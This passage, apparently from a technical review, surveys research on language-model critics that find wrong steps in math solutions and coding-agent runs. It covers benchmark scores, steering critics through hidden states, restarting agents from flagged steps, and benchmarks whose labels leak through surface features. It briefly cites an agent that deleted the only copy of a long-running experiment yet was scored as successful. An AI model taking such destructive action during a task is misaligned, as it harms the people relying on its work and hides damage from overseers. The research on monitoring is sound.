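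Graders catch more errors when a step counts as wrong if any of several runs flags it, but they also raise more false alarms, because an extra run can add flags but never remove any. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, applied this rule to eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, which together caught about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. Someone who wants to find every gap before publishing a proof may accept the extra false alarms, but the rule would be a poor choice for a monitor that halts an agent at each flag.

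### Checking its own work

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues had the three models that wrote the solutions grade their own work and each other's. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in either of the other models'.

This may reflect favouritism, but Gemini's mistakes may also be harder to see, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 was lenient with every model, and its own mistakes were the easiest for all three critics to catch. On this evidence, which model wrote the solution matters at least as much as whether the critic is grading its own work.

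All three models labelled a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take some encouragement from this, as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model can match its solve rate without checking anything. If it gets 60% of its steps right and then marks every step correct when grading, it has labelled 60% correctly. To exceed its solve rate, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

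### Scores from 2026

Results for newer critics vary widely with the material. The critic in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 faulty traces and to within one step in 94. It also correctly found no error in 97 of 100 clean traces, for an F1 of about 91.

Accuracy falls quickly on harder material. On the physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues, eight critics ranging from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged a balanced accuracy of only 0.637 without a reference answer, even though a flag counted as a detection when it was on the wrong step.

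Barkallah and colleagues tested error-finding in research mathematics. They collected 16 AI-written proofs on which expert referees had agreed, 13 flawed and three essentially correct. The proofs contained 24 distinct errors. In a single run at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors (its *recall*), and 76% of its objections matched a real error (its *precision*). Rewriting each proof into short blocks with stated premises, and checking each block separately, raised recall to 66%, or about three more errors, at about the same precision. GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched the referees', so the test was not fully independent of the model being tested.

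*Reasoning Jury* (2026), from Amazon's AGI group, reports that single critics, even frontier models, do poorly at finding defects in long reasoning traces. A panel of open models that deliberated did significantly better than Opus, Sonnet or Gemini models working alone, at 8 to 16% of the cost. The panel also gained much more than plain voting usually does, possibly because deliberation lets one member point out an error that the others missed.

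### Accepting wrong steps and rejecting right ones

A critic can accept a wrong step, which Zhou and colleagues call an *under-critical* mistake, or reject a right one, which they call an *over-critical* mistake. Strictness is the balance between the two. A critic can also detect that a solution is faulty but misidentify which step is wrong. Weak critics on *Hard2Verify* were far too lenient, but the GPT-6 models that graded agent runs for Shen and colleagues flagged most of the successful runs.

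Zhou and colleagues began by reading cases where Qwen3-8B failed as a critic. In two of them, its written check read like a justification for a verdict already reached. In the first, it approved a step that simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59, restating the step without redoing the sum. In the second, it rejected a correct area calculation because it judged the labels in a diagram unclear.

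The test of this idea used *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each position in a text and uses to predict the next word. Qwen3-8B writes one paragraph of checking per step and separates the paragraphs with blank lines. If its verdict on a step forms early, the hidden state at the blank line before that step's paragraph should already lean towards "correct" or "incorrect".

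The experiment had three stages:

1. The critic graded each of 500 faulty solutions 16 times. Zhou and colleagues kept only the solutions where at least one run accepted the whole solution and at least one found the true first error.
2. They recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before the critic discussed the wrong step, averaged it separately over the runs that accepted the step and those that rejected it, and subtracted the first average from the second. The result is a direction that points from acceptance towards rejection.
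3. On new solutions, they added a multiple of this direction to the hidden state at every blank line while the critic was writing. They built a second direction, towards leniency, from correct solutions in the same way.

On the MATH part of *PROCESSBENCH*, pushing the model in the strict direction cut under-critical mistakes by up to 33.3%, and pushing it in the lenient direction cut over-critical ones by up to 56.5%. The effect grew smoothly with the size of the push and was strongest around layer 22 of 36. The accepting and rejecting runs graded the same solutions, so the direction is unlikely to reflect only how hard the problems were.

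This is good evidence that the state before the paragraph influences the verdict, but weaker evidence that the check itself plays no real part in it. After the strict push, the critic did the sum it had skipped and gave *x* + 59. A critic has also processed the entire solution before it starts writing, so an early lean towards rejection may come from an error it has already detected. The tests cover models of up to 20 billion parameters, and larger critics may work differently.

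Making the critic stricter on every solution helps it catch more errors in faulty solutions, but it also reports more nonexistent errors in correct ones. Making it more lenient has the opposite effect. Neither change gives the critic any information about which solutions are more likely to contain errors.

F1 can hide this trade. With a prompt that told it to be more critical, the small Qwen3-1.7B improved from 14.5% to 18.0% on faulty MATH solutions and dropped from 84.2% to 58.4% on correct ones:

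before: 2 × 14.5 × 84.2 / (14.5 + 84.2) = 24.7

after: 2 × 18.0 × 58.4 / (18.0 + 58.4) = 27.5

One of the critic's two accuracies rose 3.5 points and the other fell 25.8, yet its F1 rose. F1 stays near the lower of the two accuracies, so a very lenient critic can raise its F1 just by becoming stricter, even if it gets worse at telling good solutions from bad.

Zhou and colleagues therefore made the push selective. A small trained classifier first reads the critic's hidden states for the problem and solution and estimates whether the solution is fully correct. If that looks unlikely, the method pushes towards strictness. If it looks likely, it pushes towards leniency, and in uncertain cases it does nothing. It also skips blank lines where the hidden state already points the right way. The following results are for *Hard2Verify*, where FARE-20B is a model fine-tuned for evaluation:

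| Critic | Method | Accuracy on faulty solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-20B | one run | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| FARE-20B | majority of eight runs | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7 |
| FARE-20B | selective steering | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | one run | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | majority of eight runs | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | selective steering | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |

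For FARE-20B, both accuracies rose, which a uniform push would not be expected to achieve. The result for Qwen3-8B is weaker, because its accuracy on correct solutions fell slightly and voting has a much higher balanced accuracy than steering (55.5 against 48.9). However, steering takes only about a seventh of the computation of eight votes. On *PROCESSBENCH*, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 69.9 to 72.3, about the same as four votes.

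Part of the gain must come from the classifier, which is in effect a second critic that judges whole solutions. When Zhou and colleagues removed it and made the grading stricter for every solution, the balance between the two accuracies got worse.

### Planted errors and missing steps

Researchers can plant mistakes instead of collecting natural ones, so that they know exactly where each error is. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started from 450 solutions in PRM800K in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. In the pens problem, "3 × 4 = 12" might become "3 + 4 = 7".

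The critics were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025. In the first test, each critic saw the steps up to and including the altered one and judged whether the last step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to find the error. Mittal and Arike also ran both tests on the unaltered solutions to measure false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
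| Single step: altered step flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: original step flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: some error reported | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: altered step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: unaltered solution flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

On whole solutions, the rate at which critics reported an error was 26 to 33 points higher than the rate at which they found the right one. The last row suggests that this is partly because a critic that flags 40% or more of the clean solutions will often object to a sound step before it reaches the planted error, which still counts as detection. Consistent with this, all three critics tended to name a step that was too early.

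The critics raised more false alarms on whole solutions than on single steps, but that doesn't mean they became more likely to flag a given correct step. A typical solution had 13 steps. If o4-mini wrongly flagged each step independently at its single-step rate of 10.4%, it would flag 76% of error-free solutions, well above the 40.4% it actually flagged.

The critics could often rely on symbols to find errors. When a rewrite only changed a number, o4-mini flagged the step 93% of the time, compared with 81% for more extensive rewording. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones because the later steps don't change. For example, a solution about pens that was altered to say 7 still uses 12 later. In a natural solution like the earlier one about pens, the wrong 18 carries through to the end, so the later steps are consistent with it.

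Missing steps were even harder for the critics to detect. Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps and asked the critics to rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average ratings were 2.95 for GPT-4.1, 3.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 for o4-mini, compared with a reference rating of 2.17. The critics also ranked solutions poorly by completeness, with correlations of at most 0.33 with the reference. GPT-4.1 itself produced the reference ratings, this time with access to the original solution and the deleted steps, so the exact size of the overrating is uncertain. The evidence that the critics overrated completeness is more convincing, because even the most severe critic gave solutions missing most of their middle steps an average rating near 3 out of 4.

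### What annotated labels cannot settle

Some labels are wrong. Zheng and colleagues warn that *PROCESSBENCH* may place errors at the wrong step, especially in its olympiad problems. If 10% of the labels on faulty solutions pointed to the wrong step, a perfect critic would score 90% on those solutions and an F1 of 94.7. A critic that had learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes would score higher. Yeadon and colleagues also found mistakes in an answer key. They closely reviewed 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark, and 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

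Physicists' annotations and those from a debate between two language models agreed on whether a solution had an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a wrong step, the steps matched 51.4% of the time. The lead author chose the final label when the two sources disagreed, without seeing which source had proposed which label. This decided the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, so a critic's score on such solutions partly measures its agreement with one physicist.

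Zheng and colleagues discarded disputed solutions, which gave cleaner labels but removed the cases that are hardest to judge. Critic models may therefore do worse on ordinary, unfiltered solutions.

Labels can also be incomplete. Barkallah and colleagues tested critics on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed an error. Even after eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the disclosed errors and raised several other objections per paper. The scoring counts all of these other objections as false alarms, though some may identify real mistakes that the authors never noticed or disclosed.

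Other disputes are about what counts as an error. *Hard2Verify*, like *PROCESSBENCH*, penalizes missing justifications that Yeadon and colleagues would allow. A critic that notices an overlooked case and names the step where the case analysis began gets no credit if the last step is the one labeled as wrong. Since most benchmarks compare only step numbers, a critic that names the right step for a bad reason still gets full marks.

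The first wrong step may not affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* examined why wrong steps so often have no effect on a reasoning model's answer. In 40% of these cases the model had switched to another strategy, in 33% it had checked the step and corrected it, and in 10% it had rejected the assumption behind it. A first-error label does not distinguish these errors from ones that make the final answer wrong.

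## Whether the flagged step is where the attempt was lost

A first-error label also does not show when success became unlikely, and that point is hard to see in a transcript. Shen and colleagues measured it by restarting a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs.

### Prefix value and the decisive step

The *prefix value* at a point in a run is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with the steps it has left. It starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and, in a failed run, ends at 0. The *drop* at a step is the prefix value before the step minus the value after it, and the *decisive step* is the one with the largest drop.

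Suppose a model solves the pens problem 60% of the time. In the failed attempt, it writes 12 + 5 = 18 at step 2. It would often notice the slip straight away, but rarely after using the 18 to work out the discount. The prefix values might then be:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix value afterwards | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Drop | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
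| Share of the loss | | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The drops add up to 0.6, which is the whole chance the model started with. Step 2 is the only native error, but it carries a sixth of the loss. Step 3 does its own arithmetic correctly and carries two thirds. (In real runs a drop can also be negative, when the agent partly recovers.)

The *point of no return* is the earliest step from which the prefix value stays below a small threshold. Shen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.15 and required 95% confidence, which in practice means no successes in 24 restarts. In the example, the true value after step 3 is below the threshold. But an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail 24 times in a row only about 8% of the time, so the test would probably not confirm the loss until step 4.

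### Restarting a coding agent

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that check whether each issue is fixed. The agent ran on the open model Qwen3.6-27B and attempted each of 150 tasks eight times, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. On most tasks it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, and a failed run on such a task reveals little about where the chance of success was lost. Shen and colleagues therefore took the study's 47 failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes.

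They measured each run as follows:

1. They rebuilt the agent's working environment by executing the recorded commands again, and saved a copy every five steps (every ten after step 50).
2. From each saved point, they gave the agent its original history and let it continue eight times with the steps it had left. The task's own tests decided whether each continuation succeeded.
3. Where the success rate fell by at least 0.25 between two saved points, they tested points in between to narrow the drop down, ideally to a single step, and ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest one.
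4. They ran at least 16 continuations just before and just after each step that a critic had flagged.

This took 331 continuations per run on average, or 15,576 in all.

The method needs an exact reconstruction, so Shen and colleagues dropped 24 of the 94 runs they tried to rebuild because the copies printed different output or otherwise failed to match the record. A copy that matches the record can still differ from the original run, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found with a different benchmark in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Copies restored from the same saved state agreed with each other in all 24 states tested, but differed from the original run in 9 or 20 of them, depending on how often tools failed at random. The copies had not preserved the position of the random-number generator. Shen and colleagues' checks would catch a mismatch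 that appears before the restart, but not one that appears only afterwards.

The step limit also affects the results, because about 31% of the continuations ran out of steps and counted as failures. When Shen and colleagues repeated part of the measurement on ten runs, allowing 100 new steps, the decisive step moved later in four of them. So in long runs, "lost" can mean that the agent no longer had time to recover.

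### Where the critics' labels fell

The four OpenAI critics flagged a step 162 times on the 47 failed runs and returned "no mistake" 26 times. Critics from different model generations seldom agreed.

| Position of the flagged step | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| At the decisive step | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

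At 107 of the 162 labels, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop at all.

The figure of 7 partly reflects how poorly defined the decisive step often is. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured values, it recovered the same decisive step only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, a pattern they call *erosion* as opposed to a *cliff*. Asking for one decisive step makes little sense in those runs.

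The count of 107 does not depend on locating the decisive step, but it probably overstates the number of harmless steps. With 16 continuations on each side, a real fall in the success rate from 0.5 to 0.4 would look like no drop about a third of the time. At labels after the point of no return, the success rate was also already so low that it could hardly fall further. A safer conclusion is that the critics rarely flagged a step that greatly reduced the agent's chance of success, since the measured drop was 0.2 or more at only 9 of the 162 labels.

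Most decisive steps looked harmless. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, and in 81% of decisive steps the agent only read or searched for something. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent still succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations after step 5. At step 6, it searched for the wrong class because it had decided that the fix belonged there, and all 32 continuations after that step failed. Three critics flagged step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth, o3, flagged a passing test run at step 49.

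In the run where the agent blamed a Python security fix, its chance of success dropped most one step after the step the GPT-6 models flagged, while GPT-5.5 and o3 flagged a step that came after the attempt was already lost. In the run where the critics chose steps 7 and 34, neither step decided the outcome. The agent still succeeded in 20 of 32 continuations after step 7, and its chances then gradually disappeared over about twenty steps.

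The human annotator, who had a software-engineering background, labelled 30 of the failed runs and did not do clearly better. Of the annotator's 23 labels, 2 fell at the decisive step and 10 after the point of no return. Shen and colleagues had measurements around ten of the labelled steps, and the agent's chances of success did not drop at five of them.

A repeat of the study with a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a similar result, with the critics naming the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers. Both agents come from the same model family and worked on the same benchmark, so the pattern may differ for other model families or benchmarks.

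### Restarting at a label

If a critic's label shows where a run went wrong, restarting the agent there should help. Shen and colleagues compared this policy with restarting at a measured *restart point*, the earliest step at which a fresh attempt, using only the steps that remain, would beat continuing by at least 10 percentage points. They estimated the results from the agent's original attempts:

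| When the agent starts again | Success rate, failed runs only | Success rate, all runs on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

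Restarting at the measured point raised the success rate by 0.13, while restarting at a critic's label lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. Shen and colleagues also ran 240 real restarts at measured points. The agent succeeded in 39% of them, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. They had estimated 45% for the restarts, so the gains in the table may be somewhat overestimated.

The middle column shows that on failed runs, restarting at the step the GPT-6 models flagged worked slightly better than restarting at the measured point. This suggests that misplaced labels don't explain why these critics did worse overall. They did worse because they also flagged most of the successful runs, and restarting a successful run loses the success. The measured policies avoided this risk because Shen and colleagues measured only failed runs and assumed that the policies would leave successful ones alone.

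For the GPT-6 models, the comparison mostly shows how much false alarms hurt. GPT-5.5 and o3 raised fewer false alarms, but they flagged steps so late (39 and 44 on average) that a new attempt had little time left. Restarting every failed run at step 10 beat all the other policies on those runs, so knowing early that a run will fail seems to matter more than knowing exactly which step caused the failure. A deployed agent could not run hundreds of continuations to learn that a run will fail, so it would need a way to estimate its prefix value that takes less compute.

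### Mistakes that do not lower the agent's chances

One could object that the critics were never asked to find the decisive step. Their prompt came from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which counts a step as an error if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. An agent can make such an error and still recover. In the paper's collection of 2,518 runs by coding, computer-use and science agents, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

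The objection is sound, though it does not excuse every label, since the prompt also requires an error to contribute to a wrong outcome.

Prefix value can also miss errors that the agent was bound to make, because it compares each step with what the same agent would usually do next. If a model always added 12 and 5 to get 18, its prefix value on the pens problem would be 0 from the start, so the wrong sum would cause no drop even though it ruined the answer.

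The appropriate standard depends on the use. Someone checking a proof, explaining a solution to a student, or auditing for safety needs to know which steps are wrong, even if the author later recovers from the error. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved, and prefix value would not reveal the damage.

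A program that decides when to restart an agent needs prefix values instead. In training, the choice depends on whether the developer wants to reward valid steps or steps that help the policy succeed, which is Lee and Hockenmaier's distinction between validity and utility.

Prefix values also apply only to the agent that produced them. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) used different models' continuations to choose which single action to replace in failed runs. For a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the success rate was 0.25 lower when the continuations came from a 14-billion-parameter model in the same family than when they came from the agent itself.

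Continuations from a newer version of the same agent, fine-tuned for one round, were an even worse basis for choosing the original agent's repairs. Using them lost 0.55 to 0.60 in success probability. Developers who train on prefix values would therefore have to keep remeasuring those values as the policy changes.

### Asking for a repair

Critics look more useful when they also propose a correction. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a critic reads a failed run from a simulated retail office, names one step and supplies a replacement action. The original agent then continues from that action five times. Canale and Soulis subtract the agent's success rate when it repeats its own action at the same step, to remove successes that would have happened anyway.

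On 62 failed runs, the 13 critics raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 45 points and GPT-6 Astra by 43, although both had done badly when used to guide restarts. This task was easier in one way, since the critics knew every run had failed and could not raise a false alarm. They could also supply a missing fact or action, which can make a run succeed even if it is added at a step that was not decisive.

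The subtraction matters because a second attempt can succeed by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) studied teams of agents on web tasks and found that rerunning the task without feedback fixed 6.9% of failures, compared with 3.7% when a critic gave feedback first. A successful rerun after feedback therefore doesn't show that the critic found the fault.

Agreement among critics about the faulty step was a poor predictor of successful repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the step favoured by the other critics more often than any other model but came eighth on repairs, although the differences in repair scores were too small to rank the critics reliably. In one run, seven critics rewrote an email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and all five continuations failed, although three of five had succeeded with the refund unchanged.

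### Benchmark labels that surface features give away

Restarting an agent hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so some benchmarks create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step, inserting an error and letting the agent continue. The inserted error is a better-founded label for the cause of failure than a reader's guess, but inserting it can leave traces that reveal which step was changed.

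*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) first tested whether a program could predict the labels without comparing steps. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation picked the faulty step in all 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, picked it in 58.8%. An even simpler rule, choosing the last step with any written reasoning, was right on 310 runs because the steps after the inserted error contained no reasoning.

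They then tested whether critics relied on that gap by filling the later steps with plausible reasoning, leaving the error where it was. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0. Small models that Xu and Gao had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels lost 31 to 99 points, after scoring almost perfectly on the original runs. The prompted critics mostly did not depend on where the reasoning stopped, but training on these labels had taught the small models to do so. (The word-based classifier is harder to interpret, since some inserted errors may state the mistake plainly enough to recognize in isolation.)

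Which method scores higher can also depend on the mix of errors. AFTraj, another benchmark, combines inserted errors with natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that was given only the current turn each found 82 of 163 errors. The classifier found more of the inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but far fewer of the natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). With a larger share of natural errors, GPT-4.1 would have scored higher than the classifier.

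The choice of score can also hide differences. A third benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a model can identify which agents in a team were at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

Sometimes a step's position is enough to predict the label. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up. On sets dominated by such failures, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because the labelling rule marks the point where the agent gave up unless an earlier action made the goal unreachable. Replay confirmed such an action in only 66 of 596 failures, and on failures with a confirmed action,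 choosing the last step did little better than chance. Position is much less predictive in mathematics, where several critics clearly beat every rule based on position alone on *PROCESSBENCH*.

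## Showing the critic all earlier steps or only the relevant ones

A developer who wants a critic to judge a single step has to decide how much of the solution to show it. The obvious choice is everything up to that step, since the step may depend on anything before it. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step explains the 42. The critic needs all the earlier steps to tell that the 42 is unexplained, because any step left out might contain the explanation.

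One argument for showing the critic only the relevant steps is that irrelevant text distracts language models. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, when checking whole solutions at once, approved 97% of the valid ones and 93% of the faulty ones. They suspected that irrelevant text was distracting the model.

Another argument is that graders more readily accept reasoning that reads fluently. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one copy of a model writes a proof and another grades it over many rounds. They think a plausible but wrong proof can "contaminate" the grader, which then treats fatal flaws as minor slips. Their system takes doubtful claims out of the proof and asks fresh copies of the model to prove or disprove each one. It scored 87.6% on 30 olympiad-style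 problems, but that score measures problem solving and doesn't show that context had misled the grader. In one example, an older system's grader gave full marks to solutions for 28 of the 30 problems, and most of those solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the grading prompt.

### Finding a step's premises

Mukherjee and colleagues show the critic only a step's premises. To define these precisely, let *F*(*s* | *P*) be 1 if the steps in *P* are enough to check step *s*, and 0 if they are not. Then *P* is the set of premises when

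*F*(*s* | *P*) = 1, and *F*(*s* | *P* without *p*) = 0 for every *p* in *P*.

The first condition requires *P* to be sufficient, and the second excludes unnecessary steps. The question counts as step 0. In the pens solution, step 4 needs only steps 2 and 3, so a critic checking it would not see step 1.

A language model finds the premises by reading the question, all the earlier steps and the current one, then listing the steps that the current one relies on directly. On GSM8K problems, GPT-4o found 94.4% of the premises, and 85.9% of the steps it listed were premises. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found 89.3%, but only 65.6% of the steps it listed were premises. Missing a premise does more harm than including an unneeded step, which only adds text to read, because a missing premise can make the current step impossible to check.

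Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking the models about each earlier step separately. This takes far more calls and generally gave worse results, partly because the models listed steps that mattered only indirectly. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing reasoning errors, has GPT-5 find premises with nearly the same prompt as Mukherjee's single-query approach.

### Checking a step against its premises

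Once the premises are known, the method has three stages:

1. The critic reads the step alone and checks its arithmetic.
2. The critic reads the step with the question and its premises and judges whether it follows from them. The prompt tells it to assume that the premises are correct. A step that fails either check is a native error.
3. A program follows the links between steps and their premises. If a step passed both checks but has a wrong premise, the program labels it an accumulation error.

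A critic that made no mistakes would produce these results on the pens solution:

| Step | Premises | Arithmetic | Follows from premises | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 4 = 12 | question | correct | yes | correct |
| 2. 12 + 5 = 18 | question, step 1 | wrong | makes no difference | native error |
| 3. 10% of 18 is 1.80 | question, step 2 | correct | yes | accumulation error |
| 4. 18 − 1.80 = 16.20 | steps 2 and 3 | correct | yes | accumulation error |

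The critic only has to detect the bad sum in step 2, because the links between steps then show that step 3 uses it.

The links also spread the critic's own mistakes. If it misses the bad sum, steps 3 and 4 pass too. If it wrongly flags a correct step, every step that depends on it also counts as an error. And if the list of premises for step 3 leaves out step 2, the 18 has no visible source, so the critic may call step 3 a native error. A third verdict could help with this last problem. In a baseline from *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), the critic marks a step "open" if it can't confirm the step, and "flawed" only if it can point to an explicit flaw.

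### Gains on wrong solutions and losses on correct ones

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built PERL, a dataset of 607 solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other sets. The final answer is right in 203 of the solutions and wrong in 214. For the other 190, GPT-4o inserted an error into a correct solution and changed the later steps to match.

The baseline critic saw the question and all the earlier steps, and labelled the current step directly. The figures below are the average share of steps that each critic labelled correctly. They leave out the solutions with inserted errors, which were easier for the critics.

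| Critic and problem set | Wrong solutions: all earlier steps | Wrong solutions: premises only | Correct solutions: all earlier steps | Correct solutions: premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 53.8% | 65.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 50.9% | 70.1% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 74.5% | 98.6% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH | 55.6% | 70.9% | 96.2% | 77.9% |
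| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 48.9% | 54.6% | 91.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 46.9% | 52.2% | 90.6% | 51.0% |

Mukherjee and colleagues tested seven critics on four problem sets. Accuracy on wrong solutions rose in all 28 combinations, and accuracy on correct solutions fell in 27 of them. The smallest Llama model lost so much accuracy on correct solutions that its overall score on MATH fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

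The overall scores understate this drawback because they give correct solutions less weight than faulty ones. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B's overall score rose from 58.6% to 64.5%. If the correct, wrong and altered solutions counted equally, it would have fallen slightly, from 66.2% to 65.6%.

The links probably explain much of the loss. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, independently, and each step depends on the one before. In a correct solution with seven steps, the share of steps that end up with the right label is

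(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷) / 7 = 0.67

A false-alarm rate of 10% per step is therefore enough to mislabel a third of the steps, which is about what happened with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. PERL's solutions are nearly as linear as this example. They average 7.3 steps by one of the paper's counts, and their longest chain of dependencies averages 6.0 steps.

Better premises would not have changed the results much. Replacing GPT-4o's own premises with the reference ones lowered its overall score from 79.8% to 78.7% on GSM8K and raised it from 79.4% to 82.9% on the set where they helped most.

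### How much of the gain comes from context

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that critics detect errors better when they see only the premises. But their two conditions differ in more than context. A breakdown by type of step, for the wrong GSM8K solutions, shows where the gains came from:

| Critic | What it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
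| GPT-4o | premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

The largest gains by far are on accumulation errors, which the premise method computes from the links rather than having the critic judge them. Judging from the published averages, these errors make up about 30% of the score on these solutions, so they would account for 9.5 of GPT-4o's 11.4 points of improvement and 13.7 of Llama 3.1 70B's 16.2, leaving each model a gain of only 2 to 2.5 points from everything else.

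The baseline critic's instructions for these steps were also confusing. Its prompt told it to consider only whether the current step was valid, but also to report errors inherited from earlier steps. The error definitions overlapped, since the prompt gave using a wrong value from earlier in the solution as an example of a logical inconsistency and using a wrong intermediate result as an example of an accumulation error. Step 3 of the pens solution fits both definitions, so a baseline critic that flagged it as a logical inconsistency would have received no credit despite identifying the problem.

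Native errors give a fairer comparison because the critic judges them in both conditions. GPT-4o gained 7 points on these errors and Llama 3.1 70B gained 14. But the baseline critic checked each step once, under the instruction "Mark a statement as CORRECT unless you find a specific error", while the premise method checked each step twice, with a narrower question each time, and counted an error if either check failed. Counting either failure makes a critic stricter by itself, as does counting any flag across repeated runs, and Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on correct steps fell by 8 points.

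Restricting the context also removed only about two short steps per check, which seems too little to have distracted GPT-4o badly. A typical solution has six or seven steps, so an average step has about three before it, and it has about 1.5 premises, counting the question.

Another weakness is that the reference labels for both premises and errors came from o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Two of the paper's authors checked about 10% of the data and disagreed with 5 of 71 error labels, so the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 15%. Random mistakes like these would be unlikely to create an 11-point gap. However, o1-preview saw the whole solution and the correct answer when it labelled the errors. If its labels are good enough to serve as the reference, seeing every step does not stop a strong critic from finding errors.

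Context alone can therefore explain at most the gains on native errors, and probably only part of those. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report a cleaner test, which would keep the two checks and the links and change only whether the critic saw the premises or all the earlier steps.

### An earlier test that changed only the context

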